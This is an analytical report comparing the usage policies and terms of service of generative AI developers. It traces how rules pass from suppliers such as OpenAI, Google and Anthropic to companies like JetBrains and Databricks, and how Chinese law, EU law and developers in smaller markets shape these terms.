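Rules in the same category can differ widely. All five companies had rules on child safety, but OpenAI's mentioned grooming, dangerous challenges and shaming minors about their bodies, while those of xAI, DeepSeek and Google were short and general. A missing mark in the table also does not always mean that a company had no rule on the subject. Davidson and colleagues note that Google had a clause on tracking people without their consent, though it has no mark for surveillance, and that all five had some language on fraud or deception, though DeepSeek has no mark for fraud.

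On high-stakes decisions, they found the companies' examples "fairly unanimous". xAI's single clause covered credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, legal and medical decisions. OpenAI's list included all seven areas, and both lists had insurance, legal and medical in that order. Anthropic's examples included all of these except credit, plus journalism and the media. DeepSeek had no such requirement, although it restricted professional advice without input from a professional.

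The companies nearly agree on which decisions are sensitive, but they required different safeguards. Anthropic required both human review and disclosure to the people affected, whereas OpenAI's clause required only human review. A bank that did not tell rejected applicants that it used AI could therefore comply with OpenAI's clause but breach Anthropic's.

Davidson and colleagues were mainly worried about the effect on researchers. A psychologist who wants to study emotion in social media posts may be unable to use Claude, and a study that lets participants believe they are talking to a person could breach several companies' terms. They propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. They also observe that terms typically become stricter over time. Anthropic's election rules are a clear exception, since two successive revisions loosened them.

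### What the companies agree on about liability

Terms on liability are much more uniform. Pandit and colleagues examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek from the perspective of an EU consumer. They archived 21 documents on 6 November 2025 and assessed each service's terms using 59 questions. Two people coded each service separately, and an adjudicator settled disagreements.

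None of the six promised that its service would be accurate, stable or fit for any purpose, even for paying customers. All six made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the model produced, and reserved the right to suspend or terminate accounts for violations. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction in a biography of a local politician, these terms make the user who publishes it responsible for the error, even though the company chose the training data and wrote the model's hidden instructions. Pandit and colleagues argue that consumers can't fulfil this responsibility, because they can only change the prompt and hope for a better answer.

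This arrangement dates from the first months of ChatGPT. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2024), in *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, studied 13 providers between January and March 2023 and described a "platformisation paradigm", in which providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries that merely carry what other people say, like search engines or social networks. Most had procedures for removing infringing material on request, as websites that host users' posts do. Lensa, an image app the study describes as Russian, even cited the American copyright statute behind those procedures.

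The comparison with a social network is weak, because a social network stores other people's photos, whereas an image generator makes the picture itself. Edwards and colleagues also think that the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes duties on online platforms, probably doesn't cover the models. The providers could then claim a platform's protections without its obligations.

The study reports that every provider left the risk of copyright infringement with the user, but its own table records this for ten of the 13 and marks the other three as not applicable. Midjourney was the bluntest, warning users that if their deliberate infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find you". The study found no real difference by country, size or type of model.

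*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) has the largest sample, covering the terms of 86 products collected between January and May 2025. Of these, 84 excluded or limited warranties, and 83 allowed changes to the terms without the other party's consent. Users of 75 products had to indemnify the company, or cover its losses from certain legal claims. Only two products, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, offered users any such protection if the output infringed someone's copyright.

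Newman and Sawicki also found that Janitor AI's terms send disputes to the courts of "Netherlands County", a California county that doesn't exist. They suggest that an AI tool may have written the text, which may make this a new kind of drafting error. The same county appearing in another company's terms would be strong evidence of copying.

### Whether companies protect themselves more uniformly than the public

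Both November 2025 studies cover Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. Only five of Davidson and colleagues' 15 categories of use restriction had rules from all four companies, and the rules in one of those five, abuse of the platform, mainly protect the company. The four companies match on all 15 points about service quality and user responsibility in Pandit and colleagues' two summary tables.

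That contrast is too simple. Several of the 15 points overlap, since a company that disclaims all warranties is unlikely to promise accuracy or stability. On many points, the companies agree in leaving out the same thing, which is also how two short lists of bans could look alike in Klyman's scores. The tables list Google as having the same warranty disclaimer as the others, but the paper says elsewhere that Google's terms lacked the explicit "as is" disclaimer found in the other five.

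Larger samples give a more mixed result. The table below combines Newman and Sawicki's 86 products with the 30 developers in Klyman's study.

| Clause | Mainly protects | Share with the clause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | Company | 98% | Newman and Sawicki |
| Allows one-sided changes to the terms | Company | 97% | Newman and Sawicki |
| Users indemnify the company | Company | 87% | Newman and Sawicki |
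| Bans misinformation | Public | 87% | Klyman |
| Bans harassment | Public | 87% | Klyman |
| Bans building or training competitors | Company | 73% | Klyman |
| Bans harm to children | Public | 70% | Klyman |
| Sends disputes to arbitration | Company | 55% | Newman and Sawicki |
| Bars class actions | Company | 51% | Newman and Sawicki |
| Bans political uses | Public | 30% | Klyman |
| Restricts medical advice | Public | 27% | Klyman |

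The samples differ, and Klyman left out developers that had no usage policy, so the shares for public protection are probably too high for the industry. The claim that companies converge more on protecting themselves than on protecting the public holds for basic disclaimers but not for terms on disputes. Only about half of the companies sent disputes to arbitration, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online companies in other industries.

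The disclaimers are also much older than generative AI. American commercial law gives "as is" as wording for excluding warranties, and software companies have used it for decades. A new AI company gets this language from its lawyers as part of a standard contract, which helps explain why almost all AI companies have it. By contrast, they have had only a few years to settle on rules about deepfakes or automated hiring.

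Clauses written for AI are a fairer test, and among these, clauses that protect the company are about as common as clauses that protect the public. Five of the six services in Pandit and colleagues' study banned customers from training models on the output, which protects the company. Four of the five companies in Davidson and colleagues' study had special requirements for high-stakes uses, which protect the public. The samples are too small for the difference between these proportions to be meaningful.

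The two kinds of protection are also hard to separate. In 64 of the 75 products where users had to indemnify the company, breaking the terms was enough to trigger that duty. Where those terms include the usage policy, every extra ban gives the company another ground for making the user cover its losses. A rule against unreviewed medical advice may protect patients, but it also helps the company if a patient sues.

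OpenAI's latest revision has about 200 words on using its models to train other models, covering labels, rankings, grading criteria and work done through third parties. Its rule on fraud is six words long: "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The difference suggests that OpenAI's lawyers spent more time on the training rule. OpenAI justifies that rule on safety grounds, saying that a model trained on its output can gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. That risk is real, but the ban applies only to models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own.

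## Startups that build on other companies' models

OpenAI's ban on training rival models extends to people who have never had an OpenAI account. JetBrains, a Czech company that makes programming tools, uses models from OpenAI and other developers in its AI assistant, and its own policy forbids users to build models that compete with those developers' models. Many startups also sell applications that send users' requests to another company's model, and they have to accept that company's usage policy and make their users follow it.

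### How a rule reaches the user

For example, in February 2023 OpenAI disallowed "telling someone that they have or do not have a certain health condition" and giving instructions for curing or treating one. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) made the usage policies part of its contract with business customers. Under the pass-through clause in the May 2025 version of the contract, the customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" use the service in a way that violates OpenAI's policies. The customer is also responsible for whatever people do through its application.

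In December 2023, JetBrains' own AI policy included the health rule, with "a certain health condition" changed to "a given health condition" (JetBrains, 2023). JetBrains' terms of service refer to the policy, and JetBrains can suspend or cancel the subscription of anyone who breaks it. The licence for Mellum, a coding model that JetBrains trained itself, also requires business customers to make sure that their own users follow the policy.

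Each step between the model's developer and the end user needs its own contract. Anthropic states that its usage policy applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude, but many of those people have never agreed to anything Anthropic wrote. The enterprise terms of xAI (2025) explicitly rule out a direct contract between xAI and end users, and make the customer responsible to xAI for each user.

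Suppliers differ in how much they require customers to do to make their users comply. Anthropic's older commercial terms, which still use the policy's pre-2024 name, required customers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied. Its stricter terms for schools allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the policy. Its *Service Specific Terms* also require companies on its team and enterprise plans to tell their users that the policy applies.

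None of these clauses requires the customer to copy the supplier's text. A startup could probably satisfy most of them with one sentence in its own terms that links to the supplier's policy. Some newer clauses are more specific about what the customer must pass on. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), companies that use its tool for creating synthetic voices must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, leave OpenAI's markers of AI origin in place, and require their users to do the same.

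A breach can cost a startup far more than it pays for the model. OpenAI's 2025 agreement generally caps each side's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The customer has to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's application or to use that violates the agreement. For example, a startup might pay OpenAI $6,000 a year and have a user who stops taking insulin because its app told them they didn't have diabetes. If the user's family sues OpenAI, the startup may have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees, even if they far exceed $6,000.

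### What JetBrains took from its suppliers

JetBrains has sold software for more than two decades and is not a startup, but it is unusually open about where its rules came from. It states in its 2023 policy that some restrictions exist to comply with its suppliers' policies, and that in such cases "the language adopted here is drawn from those policies".

By December 2024, JetBrains (2024) listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as suppliers. The following February, JetBrains (2025) added two rules to its policy and extended four others. Most of the new wording matches Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023).

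| Subject | Supplier's text | In JetBrains' policy from | JetBrains' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing or treating health conditions | OpenAI, February 2023 | December 2023 | "Certain" became "given" |
| Tailored legal or financial advice | OpenAI, February 2023 | December 2023 | Removed the exception for qualified review in 2025 |
| Illegal substances, goods or services | Google, March 2023 | February 2025 | Almost none |
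| Content with "unfair or adverse impacts on people" | Google, March 2023 | February 2025 | None |
| Presenting output as original work | Google, March 2023 | February 2025 | Left out "in order to deceive" |
| Automated decisions about rights or well-being | Google, March 2023 | February 2025 | Left "employment" out of the examples |
| Misleading claims of expertise | Google, March 2023 | February 2025 | None |

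JetBrains made one rule stricter than Google's by leaving out "in order to deceive". A programmer who submits the assistant's code as their own work may breach JetBrains' policy even if they did not intend to deceive anyone. JetBrains also dropped the word "users" from Google's ban on "encouraging users to commit any type of crimes", which left an ungrammatical ban on content that "encourages to commit any type of crimes".

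The borrowed rules are also out of date. OpenAI replaced its 2023 policy in January 2024, five weeks after JetBrains' version took effect. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* now covers misleading claims of expertise only if the aim is to deceive, and allows exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. In December 2025 JetBrains (2025) merged its AI rules into a policy for all its products but kept OpenAI's and Google's older wording.

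Some of the old rules have a different effect in a programming tool. OpenAI's 2023 policy banned using its models for dating apps, a rule aimed at products that ran on those models. JetBrains' users mostly write code, so JetBrains' copy of the rule, read literally, bars a programmer from using the assistant to fix a bug in a dating app. OpenAI's current policy doesn't mention dating apps, so JetBrains' customers are under a restriction they wouldn't face if they went to OpenAI directly.

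JetBrains also applies one list of rules to every model. A company that does this has to adopt its strictest supplier's rule on each subject. When Anthropic loosened its election rules in November 2026, JetBrains could not safely do the same for all users, because OpenAI still bans campaigning. But if a supplier tightens a rule, the common list has to tighten too.

The common list seems to cover even Mellum, JetBrains' own model. The 2025 policy applies its AI restrictions to models that JetBrains or its suppliers host, and the Mellum licence requires customers to follow that policy. A company that uses only Mellum would be subject to OpenAI's rule about dating apps and to a ban on developing competitors to models it has never used.

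### The version for China

In August 2024, JetBrains (2024) issued a separate AI policy for mainland China. In an April 2025 list, JetBrains (2025) named Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models, as its only model supplier there. If suppliers determined a policy's text, this policy should differ considerably from the general one.

JetBrains' policy for mainland China is almost identical to the December 2023 version. JetBrains changed the contracting company to JetBrains Shanghai, raised the age in the rule on children's data from 13 to 14, and limited use to mainland China, but the next sentence still forbids use outside "these territories", in the plural. The policy also keeps the ban on activities subject to American arms export rules and still describes it as "imposed by the AI providers", although Alibaba is unlikely to have asked for it.

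The change of age probably reflects China's data protection law, which gives extra protection to the personal information of children under 14. JetBrains added nothing else specific to China. It did not include the clauses on state power and national unity found in Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies, though its general ban on breaking laws and "governmental policies" would prohibit much of what those clauses do.

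Supplier contracts seem to add rules to a startup's usage policy but not remove them. When Google's models came with extra restrictions, JetBrains had a reason to add them. Nothing in a contract with Alibaba would oblige JetBrains to delete OpenAI's rules, and deleting them would take a lawyer's time. Alibaba's own requirements may have added nothing new, or JetBrains may have put them in its terms of service for China. The Chinese policy on JetBrains's main website is still version 1.0, without the additions from Google (JetBrains, 2024).

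### Databricks' links to each supplier

JetBrains makes an exception for Google's open-weight Gemma, which it hosts itself. For that model, its supplier list simply links to the use restrictions. Databricks also links to the terms, but for its whole catalogue. Its *Applicable model terms* covers more than 60 models from at least nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Databricks offers the links "for your convenience" and makes customers responsible for complying with whatever terms apply.

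Databricks has a smaller role with one model, TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.14.0. TypeSafe hosts the model itself, and Databricks provides only the access path, authentication and routing. TypeSafe's terms govern use of the model instead of the customer's agreement with Databricks. An administrator has to switch the model on before anyone in the customer's company can use it.

Links avoid the problems JetBrains has with old and overly broad text. A customer who uses only Claude has to follow only Anthropic's policy, and a political consultancy could benefit from the looser election rules as soon as they took effect. But a ten-person startup that lets its users choose among nine developers' models has to read nine sets of terms and notice when any of them changes. Klyman argued in 2024 that a cloud provider with many suppliers would have to enforce substantially different policies, but Databricks leaves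 much of that work to its customers.

Databricks also keeps a copy of OpenAI's policy on its documentation site. The copy dates from 7 November 2025, so it lacks OpenAI's latest changes.

Resellers can pass on a supplier's contract without rewriting it. The contract documents of Carahsoft, which sells technology to American government agencies, include OpenAI's clauses on end users word for word. This reuse is extensive, but it is not evidence that Carahsoft looked at OpenAI's rules and decided to imitate them.

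Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that these include model routers and gateways, which pass requests to models from several developers. Approved companies must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align enforcement across their services.

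An application that only uses a model to power its own features doesn't need this approval, so JetBrains' assistant is presumably exempt. Databricks looks more like the kind of service OpenAI had in mind, though OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) says existing agreements continue to apply. In 2022 OpenAI stopped reviewing individual applications before launch, but it has now brought back a form of prior review for companies that could each give thousands of others access.

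### Smaller firms and templates

Four small organisations use a supplier's policy in different ways. All four came up in searches for OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording, so they can't show how common copying is among startups.

Three of them copied OpenAI's text. A page from a project called dao-ai contains the whole February 2023 policy, including an offer of "our free moderation endpoint" and OpenAI's changelog back to 2021. The page has no added rules or named operator, so it may be a reference copy rather than a binding policy. Lunar AI published most of OpenAI's next policy as its own, and WiredWhite copied only the four universal rules.

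Nexcur's *Anthropic review log* (2026) records that on 19 April 2026 the small services firm read Anthropic's usage policy, commercial terms and privacy policy and checked them against its five lines of business, from web development to marketing. It concluded that all five were compatible but that its cybersecurity work needed continuing attention. It therefore uses Claude to draft security findings but not to exploit weaknesses, and includes that limit in its report template and review checklist. The log is Nexcur's own account, and the April review was its first entry, but it is more useful than the three copies of OpenAI's policy because it connects Anthropic's rules to a particular decision about how to work.

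Text from a template, whether a law firm's or a policy generator's, is harder to identify. JetBrains' rules against spreading viruses, overloading servers and impersonating an administrator could appear in the terms of almost any online service. They may have come from a template or from JetBrains' older contracts, or its lawyers may have written them from memory. None of the four small organisations' pages has an obvious template clause either, which is unsurprising given how the pages were found.

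JetBrains' wording could itself become a template. Law Insider, an online library of contract language, displays part of JetBrains' AI terms as sample text in its *JetBrains AI definition*. The sample is a definition, not a use restriction, but restrictions could spread the same way. A startup's lawyer could then copy a sentence that JetBrains took from OpenAI, even if the lawyer had never looked at either company's policy.

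### Which pressure is at work

The main pressure on JetBrains is coercive. Its suppliers can cut off the models its assistant depends on, and it acknowledges that it adopted some rules to comply with their terms. The contracts require the rules but not their exact wording, though copying was probably the safest and easiest way to comply. If JetBrains had paraphrased OpenAI's health rule too narrowly, its users could have followed JetBrains' policy and still put JetBrains in breach of its contract. Copying the sentence avoids this risk until the supplier changes the original.

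Saving effort is a better explanation than coercion for why old rules stay. No supplier's current policy seems to require a ban on dating apps, and Alibaba had no evident reason to care about American arms export rules. JetBrains already had a policy that its lawyers had approved, and unnecessary restrictions do it little harm as long as few customers read or follow them literally.

JetBrains' policy shows one sign of borrowing from a company outside the contracts. It refers to the American rules as the "International Traffic Arms Regulations", without the "in" before "Arms". Meta's policy for Llama 2, published five months before JetBrains' version, has the same mistake, but Meta isn't on JetBrains' December 2024 supplier list. JetBrains may have copied Meta's policy because it looked thorough, which would be mimetic, or got the phrase from a supplier's terms.

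Lunar AI's motives are also unclear. If its product ran on OpenAI's models, it had a contractual duty to make its users follow OpenAI's rules. If not, it copied them to imitate OpenAI or to save on legal fees. Readers can't tell which from the matching text unless they know who supplied the model. Judging by their pages, none of the four small organisations copied a rival startup. There is also little direct evidence of normative pressure, though templates would be a likely route for it, because a lawyer who reuses a standard clause is often following professional norms.

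### Whether a small firm can enforce inherited rules

JetBrains has fairly detailed procedures for content that users share on its servers. People review every case, with no algorithmic decision-making. Repeat offenders can lose access for 30 days, and users have six months to complain about a decision. JetBrains says the law requires it to disclose how it moderates hosted content. For breaches of the AI restrictions, the policy gives JetBrains only a general power to suspend or terminate the service, though users can complain about that too. The procedures seem to result from European law, while the suppliers' contracts mostly added more rules.

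JetBrains' terms also let it monitor the content of AI requests in transit for abuse and store some of it temporarily, according to *JetBrains AI Assistant for IntelliJ IDEA*, a guide from Defra, the British environment department.

A startup with a few employees can't review many of its users' requests by hand. If 5,000 users each send 20 requests a day, reading 1% of the requests at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours a day.

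The usual reply is that the supplier can enforce the rules itself. OpenAI receives every request an application sends to its models and has used automated and manual checks since 2022. It can train its models to refuse requests, and it gives developers moderation tools that a startup could not afford to build. It also publishes guidance for developers. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) described advice to app builders on preventing, detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material.

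A model supplier's checks work best when the violation is visible in the request. A request for malware looks much the same whichever application sends it. But a supplier that sees a request to rank job applicants can't tell whether a manager will review the ranking, or whether the applicants know about the AI. The startup can find out more easily because it designs the screens and knows its customers. For example, it could require a manager to approve each rejection, and it wouldn't need to read any prompts to do so.

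OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets it ask a customer to suspend a user's account, and lets OpenAI suspend the account if the customer doesn't act promptly. This is straightforward for accounts on OpenAI's own service, but OpenAI may not control the account of someone using a startup's application. Its remaining option is then to limit or suspend the startup's access, so one abusive user could interrupt the service for everyone else. The startup therefore has a good reason to act when OpenAI complains, but a weaker reason to look for violations that OpenAI hasn't noticed.

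Privacy arrangements can further limit a model developer's ability to enforce its policies. Nexcur uses Anthropic's zero-retention option where it is available, which leaves Anthropic with less material to examine if someone reports abuse later. When a startup runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer sees none of the requests, so the startup alone is left to enforce any restrictions in the licence.

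## Developers in China, Europe and smaller AI markets

JetBrains took many of its rules from the companies that supply its models. Chinese developers take many of theirs from government regulations, some of which are older than the companies. EU law requires model providers to disclose their usage policies but lets them decide the content. Developers in smaller markets often write no policy, because they either build on a foreign model and pass on its licence or release their work under a standard open-source licence.

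### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures on generative AI have applied to services for the public since August 2023. Article 4 forbids providers and users to generate content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Article 9 requires providers to have a service agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties, and providers can use it to forbid the content listed in Article 4.

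The Basic Safety Requirements of February 2024 added a list of 31 risks that, according to Klyman, developers must prohibit. Eight concern "core socialist values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations such as unfair competition, seven individual rights such as privacy, and two inaccurate answers in specialised services. But most of the document is about training data and the model's behaviour. For example, companies must write at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A company could pass that test without mentioning any of the 31 risks in its user agreement.

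The Interim Measures still apply in late 2026, despite their provisional title. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. A national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced the Basic Safety Requirements that November, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a new article on AI followed in January 2026. Of these, the labelling rules have had the clearest effect on user agreements.

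Lawyers help companies keep up with AI rules. Three of the six articles in *汉坤专递* (2026), a digest from the Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices, are about AI, including a survey of China's AI rules and advice on the legal risks of what users type and what models produce. Such digests are a likely route for normative pressure, the influence of shared professional standards.

### The old list in DeepSeek's first agreement

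DeepSeek's first English user agreement, written for the alpha test of its chatbot, lists 12 kinds of illegal content that users must not try to get from the model. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* matched the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu with the Interim Measures, but most of the bans on DeepSeek's list are much older than those measures. The list includes all nine bans from China's 2000 rules on internet information services, in the same order, with three others inserted.

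| Items in DeepSeek's list | Earlier Chinese text |
|---|---|
| 1–4. Constitution; state power and secrets; state honour; ethnic hatred | Internet rules of 2000, items 1–4 |
| 5. Insulting martyrs, whitewashing wars of aggression | Law on heroes and martyrs, 2018 |
| 6–8. Religious policy and cults; rumours; obscenity, gambling and violence | Internet rules of 2000, items 5–7 |
| 9. Unlawful assemblies and demonstrations | Internet news rules of 2005 |
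| 10. Slander and violations of others' rights | Internet rules of 2000, item 8 |
| 11. Harming international relations and peace | Unclear |
| 12. Anything else the law prohibits | Internet rules of 2000, item 9 |

Chinese websites have repeated the nine bans in their user agreements for two decades, so a lawyer drafting a chatbot's terms in 2023 would probably have had them in a template already. The list comes from the state, so the pressure to include it was originally coercive, but DeepSeek might have included it even without the Interim Measures. The shared source also explains why Baidu's agreement has similar bans without either company having copied the other.

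DeepSeek took some wording from the Interim Measures. Its clause on violations lists the measures' steps against illegal use in the same order, from warnings to keeping records and reporting to the authorities.

Another part of the agreement probably came from a discussion forum. It forbids "direct derogatory comments about content created by other users" and vulgar language towards them. Chatbot users don't see each other's content, so the rule almost never applies. The agreement also protects people from discrimination by region, occupation, gender identity, sexual orientation and other characteristics, a longer list than in many American policies.

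The English text is evidently a translation. One clause refers to "Depth Seeker", a literal rendering of DeepSeek's Chinese name. Another bans the use of "variants, harmonies and other ways" to get past the filters. "Harmonies" almost certainly translates *xieyin*, or homophones. Chinese internet users often replace a censored word with one that sounds the same, but an English reader could hardly guess that the clause refers to this practice.

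### DeepSeek's terms for foreigners

DeepSeek's (2026) English terms, last updated in March 2026, no longer include the list. They don't mention the constitution, state power, martyrs, cults or demonstrations.

| Subject | First English agreement | March 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state and public order | Detailed bans | No specific ban |
| Registration | Real name | Email or third-party account |
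| Commercial use | Only with permission | No general ban |
| Building or training other models | No competing products | Training allowed, including distillation |
| Decisions about people's credit, jobs or health | No rule | Human review required |
| AI labels | No removal without consent or a legal reason | No deleting, altering, forging or hiding |
| Serious violations | Reports to the authorities | Reports to the authorities |

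Much of the newer text comes from OpenAI's terms of use, the general contract for ChatGPT. DeepSeek assigns ownership of the output to the user, warns that "Outputs may not be unique", and caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the last 12 months' payments. The wording of these provisions matches OpenAI's almost exactly. But DeepSeek also lets users train other models on the output, and gives distillation as an example, while OpenAI forbids users to develop competing models with its output.

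The clause on important decisions also comes from OpenAI. It covers "credit, educational, employment, housing, insurance, legal, medical, or other important decisions", a list that has been in OpenAI's terms of use since early 2024. OpenAI prohibited using output about a person for such decisions, but DeepSeek allows it after human review. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* quotes nearly the same list from xAI. It reports no such requirement at DeepSeek in November 2025, so DeepSeek probably added the clause in the following four months.

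DeepSeek's ten bans on harmful content have a different source, which is harder to identify. They apply to "content or a chatbot", give "sexual chatbots" as an example, and require chatbots that imitate celebrities to be labelled "unofficial" or "parody". This looks like a policy for a service where people build and share characters, a feature DeepSeek's own app doesn't offer. The rules are still relevant because the terms for DeepSeek's developer platform require its customers to follow them, and those customers do build chatbots.

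DeepSeek's ban on hacking includes "forging TCP/IP packet names or partial names", a phrase that seems to have been translated from English into Chinese and back. Internet packets have headers but no names. American website terms have long forbidden people to forge packet headers, and Chinese user agreements contain a version in which "header" has become "name".

Chinese law is still present, but less obvious. Users must observe "voluntariness, equality, fairness, and good faith", the principles that China's e-commerce law sets for online merchants. They must not use "algorithms, data, platforms, etc." to establish a monopoly, which the Interim Measures forbid in nearly the same words. That rule makes sense for a large technology company but not for a student who wants help with an essay. The ban on deleting, altering, forging or hiding AI labels uses the same four verbs in the same order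 as the 2025 labelling rules, but omits the requirement that the act be malicious.

A foreign user who asks DeepSeek for a satire of the Chinese government therefore breaks no specific rule, but may still breach a general one. The terms also prohibit uses restricted by "laws and administrative regulations", a standard phrase in Chinese legislation. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* found that disputes with DeepSeek go to Hangzhou. The political list may still partly apply through these clauses, even though DeepSeek no longer shows it to English readers.

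DeepSeek also publishes the *DSeek Terms of Use* (2026) for the UK. They have the same date and operator but a different brand name, perhaps because of a trademark problem.

Baidu, too, has separate documents for China and abroad. The international terms of Baidu AI Cloud require customers to obey applicable law and avoid "fraudulent or deceptive conduct". A separate user agreement has supplements for particular countries. Under an agreement for Baidu's Chinese cloud site, preserved in the *tos pp dataset*, a collection of terms on Hugging Face, the Chinese version prevails over the English one. These contracts cover cloud services, so they differ from the ERNIE chatbot's rules partly because the products differ.

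Other Chinese companies' terms share some wording with DeepSeek's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) begin by describing a "platform with generative artificial intelligence services as its core function" delivered through websites, applications and "other innovative forms". DeepSeek's terms contain a very similar description. The Interim Measures don't, so one company may have copied the other, or both may have used the same template.

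### Alibaba's two usage policies

In April 2024, Stanford CRFM (2024) listed Alibaba's Qwen-VL among the models without a usage policy. Alibaba now has at least two policies for its AI services, one in Chinese and one in English, that share little text.

Alibaba's *使用政策* (2025), the usage policy for the Qwen chatbot, took effect on 13 December 2025. It combines Chinese regulations with translated foreign text.

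| Subject | Likely source | What Alibaba changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or illegal activities | Google's policy on prohibited uses | Left out child abuse and terrorism |
| Decisions about credit, jobs, housing and so on | OpenAI's terms of use | Allowed them after human review |
| Sexual suggestion, comments on disasters, regional discrimination, bad habits in minors | Chinese rules on online content, 2019 | Turned discouragement into a ban |
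| Evading filters with homophones | Text shared with DeepSeek's first agreement | Added jailbreaks and false identities |
| Labelling posts made with AI | Chinese labelling rules, 2025 | Named Douyin, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu |
| Private use of output | Japanese copyright law | Almost nothing |

The match between Alibaba's policy and Google's is unusually clear. Google's policy bars users from dangerous or illegal activities and other violations of applicable law, then introduces a list of content they may not generate or distribute. Alibaba's fourth rule is a translation of that introduction, and its first four examples follow Google's order: intimate images without consent, self-harm, access to illegal or regulated goods, and the use of personal data or biometrics without consent.

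The next four examples come almost word for word from China's 2019 rules on online content. Those rules distinguish illegal information, which nobody may publish, from "bad" information, which people should guard against and resist. Inappropriate comments on natural disasters fall into the second category. Alibaba kept the label "bad information" but put these items in a list of things users must not generate. Its policy is therefore stricter than the regulation on, for example, a tasteless joke about an earthquake.

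Alibaba's policy also states that copyright law generally permits users to use AI output "within a personal, family or similarly limited scope". This is nearly a translation of Article 30 of Japan's Copyright Act, and it even includes the exception's short name in brackets. South Korea's law has similar wording, but China's exception covers personal study, research or appreciation, so the policy gives Chinese users a summary of another country's law. The drafters probably worked from a Japanese company's guidance on generative AI, or adapted a policy that Alibaba had written for Japanese customers.

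Alibaba's English *Usage Policy* uses two headings from Anthropic's policy, "Universal Usage Standards" and "High-Risk Use Case Requirements", and Anthropic's unusual term "model scraping", which means training a model on another model's output. Its introduction has a sentence about training models to refuse harmful instructions that comes from OpenAI's 2024 policy with small changes. Its ban on inferring emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" uses the EU AI Act's wording. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, while Alibaba's exception covers whatever the law permits.

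The English policy covers voting machines, predictive policing and conspiracy theories, but has none of the clauses on disasters, regional discrimination or homophones. Alibaba evidently sees the two audiences as answering to different authorities, and based each policy on texts that would look familiar to its audience.

The English policy is written to cover Alibaba's "open-source models" as well, but it probably doesn't bind developers who have accepted only Qwen's Apache 2.0 licence.

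### The EU's disclosure duty

The final version of the AI Act, as Klyman observed of an earlier version, requires disclosure but no particular bans. Article 53 has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These rules require providers to include the usage policy in technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and in the information they give to companies that build the model into their own systems. Providers don't have to publish the policy. The EU's code of practice for these providers includes a form where they can supply a link to the policy or a copy of it, or state that they have none.

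Many open-source models are exempt even from this, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences set user thresholds, as Meta's Llama licence does. European law therefore gives developers a small reason to choose Apache 2.0 over a custom licence, and no reason to add use restrictions.

The Act influences usage policies much more through the practices it bans outright, such as social scoring. These bans apply to companies and their business customers whatever their contracts contain, but three non-European companies, OpenAI, Writer and Alibaba, have included some of them in their usage policies. Copying the Act's wording is an easy way for a company that sells worldwide to warn its customers about European law.

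In April 2024, Mistral, the best-known European developer, kept some of its rules in the terms for its developer platform and others in a "Chat Moderation Policy" within the terms for its chatbot, Le Chat. Klyman took Mistral's bans from both. Mistral has since adopted a standalone usage policy. The Act may have contributed, because a single document is easier to give to a regulator. But Mistral could have been following Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already had standalone policies.

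The German company Aleph Alpha kept its usage restrictions in section 4.8 of its terms and conditions in 2024. It gave customers the model's weights to run on their own premises, where it couldn't monitor their use, so the contract mattered more.

### Eight models from smaller markets

The 30 policies Klyman studied included none from India, Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia, Latin America or Africa. The open-weight models below come from those places and the United Arab Emirates.

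| Developer and model | Market | Terms for the model | Author of the use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII, Falcon 180B (2023) | UAE | Own licence and usage policy | TII, mostly with borrowed text |
| LG, EXAONE 3.5 (2024) | South Korea | Own non-commercial licence | LG |
| AI Singapore, SEA-LION v3 (2024) | Southeast Asia | Gemma or Llama licence | Google or Meta |
| ELYZA, Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B (2024) | Japan | Llama 3 licence | Meta |
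| Maritaca AI, Sabiá-7B (2023) | Brazil | Research-only terms of the first LLaMA | Meta |
| Inception, Jais-13B (2023) | UAE | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Sarvam AI, Sarvam-M (2025) | India | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Lelapa AI, InkubaLM (2024) | South Africa | Non-commercial Creative Commons licence | No list, but no commercial use |

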